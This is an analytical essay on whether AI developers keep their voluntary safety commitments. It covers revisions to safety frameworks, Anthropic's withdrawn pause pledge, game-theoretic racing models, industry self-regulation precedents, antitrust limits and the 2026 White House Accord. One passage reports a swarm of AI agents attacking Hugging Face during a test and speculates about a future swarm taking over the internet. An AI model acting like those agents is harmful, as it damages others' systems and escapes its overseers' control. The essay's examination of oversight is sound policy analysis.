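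A company's rank depends heavily on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind higher. Meta had made somewhat more explicit promises, but Google DeepMind did better once scorers included things like safety research, so these rankings don't settle which company is safer.

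### What happens when companies revise their promises

A company can edit its framework whenever it likes, so a scorecard goes out of date quickly. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu looked for each old commitment's counterpart in the new version and judged whether any change was material, meaning that it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, when it applied or how firmly it bound the company. Changing "we will" to "we may" counts as material, but renumbering a section does not.

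Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The pattern doesn't depend on any one company, since the share stays between 67 and 78 percent whichever developer is left out.

The 75 percent figure, however, excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which Meta added in one revision. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, 48 percent of all material changes weakened the frameworks. Zhu also counts a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Leaving out those mixed changes lowers the 75 percent to 70.

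The figures also give every change equal weight. Microsoft's switch from promising to discuss improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The figures are therefore decent evidence that companies loosen old promises more often than they tighten them, but they can't measure how much less safe the result is.

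Zhu's second measure is the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that a reader couldn't identify from the company's own account of the revision. It comes in a strict and a lenient form:

- strict rate = (changes not announced + changes announced only vaguely) / all material changes
- lenient rate = changes not announced / all material changes

Suppose a company changes ten commitments in four sections of its framework and publishes a blog post about the revision. The post clearly describes four of the changes, including that the company will now test its models every six months instead of every three. It covers three more in two vague lines, one saying that the company has "updated its governance processes" and a similar one about testing. It doesn't mention the other three.

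| Section of the framework | Clearly announced | Vaguely announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Governance | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Publication | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All sections | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The strict rate is (3 + 3) / 10, or 60 percent, and the lenient rate is 3 / 10, or 30 percent. If we count whole sections instead, and treat a section as announced when the post is clear about at least one change in it, testing and security pass. The strict rate for the same blog post then falls to 2 / 4, or 50 percent, and the lenient rate to 1 / 4, or 25 percent. The first pair of rates is more useful for checking a particular commitment, and the second for getting a general picture.

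Across eight revisions, companies failed to clearly announce 252 of 392 material changes, a strict rate of 64 percent. They didn't mention 118 of the 392 at all, a lenient rate of 30 percent. When Zhu counts by section instead, the strict rate is 49 percent and the lenient rate is 20 percent.

These rates omit xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 percent. The rates also omit five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Including those would lower the strict rate.

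Some companies' failures to disclose that they had weakened their commitments are hard to excuse. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The next version of its safety policy left outside testing to the company's discretion, but none of the twelve items in the list of changes mentioned this. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. It removed the number while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. Meta was more candid, telling readers that its rule for models rated high-risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

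Companies failed to clearly announce 70 percent of the changes that weakened their safety promises, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies seem to describe weakening changes more vaguely, but not to leave them out much more often. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether this is deliberate, which seems right, since the people who write announcements may just be keener to talk about what they have added.

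This is a single-author preprint. The language model Claude did the first round of coding, and its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then checked many of the codes by hand, but no other person coded anything, and the later reliability checks also used Claude models. They agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether a company had announced a change clearly or vaguely, so the 64 percent figure is less reliable than the 75 percent figure.

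A company may also have a good reason to weaken a promise, such as finding that a rule it wrote in 2023 was a bad one. But an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework will miss any promises it has since weakened or dropped, so a company could pass every audit by rewriting its promises often enough.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented rewrite of a safety promise is Anthropic's. The company launched its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted anything similar (Anthropic, 2023). In the first version, it committed to pause scaling or "delay the deployment of new models whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability" to follow the required safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this pledge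 perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Models at the time needed Level 2 safeguards. A model that could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons would need Level 3, with filters against misuse and better protection against theft. Anthropic left Level 4 and above mostly undefined, because nobody had built models that advanced and it was hard to say what safeguards they would need.

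After a year Anthropic reviewed its own record and reported a few small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The argument is reasonable, but the change also shows how easily a company can loosen a commitment it has failed to meet.

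The same revision, in October 2024, changed what Anthropic would do if a model needed Level 3 safeguards that weren't ready. The company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive could approve substitute measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu counts this as a weakening that Anthropic never announced. That seems a little harsh, since the company said at the time that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated that commitment, and under it the company would still pause some training runs until Level 3 security was in place.

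Anthropic switched on its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, so at least one if-then commitment worked roughly as intended. Anthropic says meeting it came at "reasonable costs". But version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released the same month, no longer required Level 3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that such thefts hardly affected the risks in question.

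By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had reached the next threshold, which concerned their ability to automate AI research. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a full rewrite. The timing looks awkward, though the rewrite must have been under way for more than two weeks.

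Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removes the general promise to pause. The company promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if its competitors all have strong safeguards. Outside those two situations, the strictest precautions are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

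Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also found problems with both parts of its if-then commitments. It was harder than the company had expected to tell whether a model had met the "if" condition. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The safeguards required by the "then" part might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic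 cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from governments. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be providing such help by the time models became this capable, but they were not.

The company gave a blunter version to Business Insider. According to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

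In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will release models based on arguments it considers reasonable. He also complains that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, argues that the policy was never as binding as people thought. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it concedes most of what critics of voluntary commitments believe. If a company may withdraw a promise when its rivals don't match it, the promise gives the public little protection when those rivals are racing.

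In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases it must submit the report to outside reviewers. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, a freedom no company had promised when Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2. None of Anthropic's models met the conditions for compulsory outside review when the policy came out. In April 2026 the company allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request such a review.

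Within six weeks of version 3.0, Anthropic also reported that it had met two of the safety goals that it sets and grades for itself. One goal was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is easier than completing them. In the same update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, a freedom it had always had and its competitors share. By July it had revised the policy for the fourth time since February, according to the version list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

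Anthropic did at least explain publicly, and at length, why it ended the pledge. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind that came without a clear justification. But Zhu finds that Anthropic didn't clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0. For example, it never mentioned that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

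Anthropic met its policy's demands while they were manageable and withdrew its pledge to pause when it expected them to become too burdensome. It did so before it had to choose between stopping and breaking its word, so it didn't break the promise in the ordinary sense. This is almost exactly what we would expect from Bores's argument. Anthropic may even be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good. If so, the change was sensible, and it is also a reason to doubt that any company's solo promise to stop will last.

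Anthropic's history alone can't establish a rule for all developers, especially since it had promised more than its rivals and so had more to withdraw. But if the developer with the highest-scoring framework couldn't keep this promise, a less committed one probably couldn't either.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from releases where keeping a safety promise went against the company's interests. Companies probably already have this evidence, since their records should show when a model was otherwise ready, which safeguards were still missing, and when the company released it. If an auditor read those records for ten releases and found that the company's safety framework had delayed three of them by a month, Zuckerberg would have much better evidence for self-policing than his own account of Meta's delays. If the framework had never delayed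 a release, or if companies had tended to loosen a threshold shortly before a model reached it, that would strongly support Bores's position.

The audits companies now promise are narrower. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. G42's yearly audits are also meant to verify compliance with its framework. Even these audits would help if companies published them in full, because they could show which scores of zero in the White House study reflected broken promises and which reflected only a lack of disclosure.

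An auditor would also need to know which version of a promise to use. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take very little work, since the people revising a framework already have both versions. Zhu has also released the underlying texts and codes, so a few human coders with no stake in the result could check the 75 percent figure fairly soon.

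Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies while it has a significant lead, and may eventually provide a test of whether the company keeps its promises. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has such a lead, so outsiders would need to see how it reached that judgement as well as what it did next.

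## Do safety agreements between rival developers hold?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared that its rivals would carry on without it. An agreement among the rivals could remove that fear, since a company doesn't fall behind if its competitors slow down too. But each company would do best if the others slowed down and it didn't, so each would be tempted to cheat. Whether such an agreement lasts depends mostly on whether its members can detect cheating and make it unprofitable.

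### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose to develop AI carefully or quickly. The payoffs below are invented, and they leave out the public, who would bear most of the harm from an accident.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A goes fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Two rival developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or go fast. If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A earns 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go fast and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

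Now suppose the companies agree to be careful, and a company that goes fast pays a penalty if someone catches it. Let p be the chance of detection and F the size of the penalty. Going fast against a careful rival now earns 4 − pF on average, so a company will keep to the agreement in a single round only if

3 ≥ 4 − pF, which means pF ≥ 1.

If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty has to be at least 4, which is everything the cheat earned. An agreement fails this test if it lacks either penalties or inspections, however strong the other is.

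Real companies meet again with every new generation of models, so the threat of retaliation might do the work of a penalty. Suppose each company is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is close to 1 for a patient company and lower for one that is impatient or expects the race to end soon. Being careful forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Careful conduct is therefore stable if

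3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

That condition is easy to meet, so agreements between developers would hold fairly easily if it described AI well. But it assumes that the victim notices the cheating after one round. If noticing takes k rounds, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/3, so a two-round delay raises the minimum discount factor from 1/3 to about 0.58, and a four-round delay to about 0.76.

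The victim of cheating also has to be able to retaliate. Suppose that one round of cheating gives the cheat, with probability q, a lead so large that its rival never catches up, and the cheat then earns 4 in every later round. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(3(1 − q)). When q is one half, the companies need a discount factor of at least 2/3. When q reaches two thirds, no amount of patience is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, who has started to ask for an agreement, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If he is right, a decisive lead has become more likely and agreements have become harder to sustain.

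A new entrant can also break the agreement. If a third company that hasn't signed goes fast, and this is enough to put careful companies in the losing position, each signatory earns 0 by staying careful and 1 by going fast. The signatories can threaten one another but not the newcomer, and each then has a reason to leave even though the others have kept their word.

One can also dispute the payoffs. If Zuckerberg is right that unsafe models drive customers away, the payoff of 4 is really less than 3, and a company that expects its rival to be careful will be careful as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that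 require little sacrifice, but less so for giving up months of progress, and Amodei himself wants legislation for that.

Two published models extend this simple game. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that can't make agreements. Each team gives up some safety for speed, and the fastest team wins. The less safety the winner kept, the more likely a disaster that hurts everyone. More teams and more hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, information about how capable each team is can also raise the risk, because teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain from giving up a little more safety.

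This suggests that inspectors should be careful about what they pass on. It doesn't undermine the case for detection, because companies could learn whether a rival had kept its safety promises without learning how good its next model was.

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models developers who choose whether to sign a safety agreement and are penalized if they sign and then break it. Penalizing every risky project sometimes suppressed projects that would have benefited society. Voluntary commitments backed by penalties gave good results in all the short races modeled. An agreement can therefore work even if joining is voluntary, but this result depends on someone being able to punish members who break it. Neither model was fitted to data on real AI companies, so it helps to look at industries that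 have tried such agreements.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety that every member had to accept. King and Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that factories reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted heavily for their industry were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

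A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared similar plants inside and outside the program and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. The reason is uncertain, but members may have relied on the program's good name instead of cleaning up. In the years that King and Lenox studied, the association didn't require outside audits or expel companies for falling short, so a member could benefit from the program's reputation without meeting its standards. The association later required outside certification.

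The American nuclear industry did much better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, so a badly run utility is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

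The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with the power to close a plant. It used that power in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), recounts that INPO then told the utility's board that senior management was at fault, and that the top executives soon left.

American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable over the following decades. The government was also tightening its rules in that period, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO. But unlike Responsible Care, INPO inspected its members regularly, and members that did badly faced real consequences.

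INPO also had an easier problem than AI developers do. Utilities mostly served their own territories, so a careless one couldn't take its neighbor's customers. Plants ran for decades, which gave utilities reason to be patient, and nobody could open a new plant without a license. Utilities also had a strong common interest in safety, because a serious accident at one plant might have led the government to close all of them. AI developers share some of that interest, but they compete for the same customers and staff, and a newcomer needs no license.

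### What AI developers have promised one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes methods for testing models and supports safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information helps because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

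But the Forum doesn't inspect its members, decide when they may release a model, or require them to slow down when others do. A company loses very little by keeping the promises it makes as a member, so the Forum's survival is weak evidence that an agreement that required members to give up more would last.

Some companies have instead made commitments in their own safety frameworks depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's weakened pledge to delay development also depends on competitors, because it lapses if the company loses its lead.

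These clauses look like the retaliation that keeps a repeated game stable, because a rival that knows OpenAI will respond has slightly less to gain by lowering its safeguards first. But OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, including one that never promised anything, so the least careful company could trigger it. Other companies with similar clauses could then respond to OpenAI. The duty to stay more protective than the rival would slow this process, though OpenAI would judge whether it had met that duty. The clauses also only permit companies to lower their standards, and none commits a company to raise its safeguards when a rival does.

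### The proposal to slow down together

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement fairly described the race game its signatories were playing, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

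Amodei took up the idea on 12 September. He was worried about the speed of AI progress and about an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. He also thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research.

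Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, similar to what employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones. The plan addresses the weak points of the game quite well, since evaluators would make cheating easier to detect and global coordination would deal with developers outside the agreement. But it lacks a penalty, and Amodei seems to look to government for that, since he wants it to require the other companies to accept evaluators too.

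But he didn't want companies to wait for it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that passing laws takes time and that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, "is currently winning that AI race". A slowdown that froze the order of the companies would benefit the leader. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, during an argument on X that Fortune (2026) reported. According to a copy of his post archived by The Code, Anthropic would prefer to slow only the very best models and leave companies that are catching up alone. If Anthropic means this, the proposal would put it at a disadvantage.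 But it would also narrow the gap between the companies, and a closer race is more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Those outside the agreement remain a problem too. The state newspaper China Daily called the proposed arrangement a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. It had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei's plan also involved keeping advanced chips from China. A country has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects others to use the slowdown to stay ahead of it.

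Detection has improved somewhat. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment, but complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. This difficulty was predictable, because an evaluator with full access can see what a company most wants to hide from its competitors, and may also work with several of those competitors.

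At the end of November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave an unusually clear indication of how far a company will restrain itself when its rivals aren't bound to do the same. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long, for a law covering every frontier developer. He said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait, and he may have wanted to try a short one first, but competition is the obvious explanation for much of the gap.

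Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic observes even the 14 days. The rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work rather than capabilities work.

### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification.

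Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a slowdown as per se illegal under antitrust law, because rivals who agree to develop more slowly are arguably agreeing to restrict output. They think a court would take a very different view of an agreement to fund safety research jointly that let each company set its own timetable. Embedded evaluators carry even less legal risk, since a company can admit them without coordinating with rivals.

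The details that make an agreement credible may also weaken its legal position. Anthropic has said that a credible pause needs to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Lawfare notes that these terms make a pause more likely to hold but also make it look like a detailed pact among competitors about when to release products. A private system of fines for releasing a model early would fit the game theory, but it would probably be the hardest arrangement to defend in court.

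Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI). The plaintiffs allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down together and that subscribers will get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Public replies to an essay seem like weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed timetable would be much stronger evidence.

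Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

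Antitrust officials weren't keen on an exemption for cooperation on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these remarks, suggests a 2014 government statement on sharing information about cyber threats as a model, but warns that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on pace or release dates.

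So Kanter is probably right about shared warnings and common tests, the sort of work the Frontier Model Forum already does. His answer doesn't help much with an agreement about speed, which is the kind that would end the race. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from the safer kinds of cooperation, where the benefit is plain. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

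Antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not slow down. The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration in advance. Developers that submitted a specific plan, with dates and limits, would be taking a real step toward an agreement, whereas asking for a broad exemption commits them to nothing.

### The White House Accord

The agreement that developers did sign, on 29 September 2026, says nothing about speed. Sundar Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company promised four layers of control:

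1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
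4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that problems are fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring think could raise antitrust concerns of its own.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it has no penalties and no federal agency supervises it. Each company can choose its own auditors and tests, because the Accord specifies neither. The Federal Trade Commission might still treat a broken public promise as deception, but Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

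In the game's terms, F is close to zero, but the gain from cheating is also small, because a company can run all four layers without delaying a release. The text requires companies to fix the problems they find, but doesn't require them to hold back a model until they have. The Accord may therefore hold because it requires little that the signatories weren't already willing to do, which is the reason Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave for many treaties. Compliance will become a burden only if an auditor finds something serious shortly before an important release.

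White House officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates. CNA reports most of the terms, some of which are firmer than others.

| Date | What the companies will do | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce technical controls that monitor their models | "agreed to" |
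| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" |

The companies are due to deliver only "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They had promised the controls themselves in September. Companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree on the scope of its work before it knows which standards it will audit against.

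Defenders of the Accord don't claim that it is complete. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and wouldn't be the last step, as Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The National Law Review makes a better case for it, arguing that managers shouldn't be the only people who decide whether their own controls work and that detailed government rules could quickly go out of date. An outside audit that reports to directors deals with both problems, and banks and public companies are used to such audits. The deadlines also count in the Accord's favor, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. The Biden White House never set up a way to check the 2023 commitments.

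Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, welcomes independent assessments but objects that the Accord doesn't define who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without those definitions, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, perhaps on controls that it helped to design. Customers could easily mistake the report for a verdict on the whole system.

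Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), which calls for rules to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, was also written by an auditor who would probably benefit. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who doesn't sell audits, also worries about lenient auditors, and the Accord has so far done nothing to address the problem.

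### What early 2027 could show

All six companies will probably meet most of the dates, because signing a contract with an auditor takes a few weeks and holding a committee meeting takes an afternoon. Meeting the dates would show that the companies take the Accord seriously enough to avoid embarrassment, but it would be little evidence of what they would do under pressure.

The companies' contracts with their auditors would be more informative. A company that takes the agreement seriously should be willing to publish its auditor's name, what the auditor may inspect, who can end the contract, and whether the auditor has done other work for the company. The most important term is whether the auditor may publish a bad result without permission. If several companies keep these terms secret, or all six hire auditors that agree to look only at paperwork, Desai's criticism will have proved correct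 within a few weeks.

The minimum standards, due at the end of January, will show whether the rivals have an agreement at all. The White House calls them "internal" standards, which could mean one shared minimum or six different documents. If the minimum is shared, each company could see whether another had failed to meet it. Otherwise, the Accord would be closer to a set of separate safety frameworks, which each company could rewrite as it pleased.

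The response to a missed deadline would be the best early evidence of whether companies face sanctions for breaking the Accord. If one company still had no auditor in February, and the White House or the other signatories publicly pressed it until it hired one, the Accord would have at least INPO's power to embarrass companies. If nobody reacted, other companies could expect to break inconvenient promises without consequence.

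## What happened to American state AI safety bills between draft and law

Unlike the White House Accord, a statute can impose penalties, but legislators may reduce them before the bill becomes law. In both California and New York, the maximum fine in the final law is at least 90 percent lower than in the bill the legislature first passed. California also dropped yearly outside audits and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of disaster. Some of the other deleted clauses were bad, so counting deletions would exaggerate what the public lost.

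### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed for a hearing that April, applied before a company began training a model. The developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. If it couldn't, it could still train the model with safeguards such as tight security, a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down, but it couldn't start while an unreasonable risk remained.

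Parts of this were very hard to carry out. The developer had to sign the certificate before the model existed, and the certificate had to allow for changes outside experts might later make to the model. In a July 2024 letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that a company can't describe every test in detail before a training run that lasts several months. It also asked legislators to remove the references to perjury.

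Legislators weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. By the time it reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered only models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, but it also required outside audits, according to the committee's analysis. In August Wiener made another large set of amendments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury, and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent danger. Developers would record specific tests before releasing a model instead of before training it. But the amendments also required companies to publish their safety plans and audit reports, instead of sending them only to the state,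 and let the state write binding rules for auditors.

Both houses passed the amended bill at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risk. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a large model would face strict standards even when doing something trivial. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

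The amendments had made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's complaint about size. The early version also covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as those above the computing threshold, however little computing it had used. By August, legislators had removed that clause while making the bill more acceptable, which opened a gap that Newsom partly based his criticism on. The clause wouldn't have covered a narrow model built for one dangerous purpose, and Newsom would probably have vetoed the early version too.

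Newsom wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", and he did not criticize the audits or the size of the fines.

### What survived in SB 53

SB 53 began in 2025 as a modest bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July Wiener made the bill stricter by adding duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The expanded version set a maximum fine of $10 million, required outside audits from 2030, and let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer.

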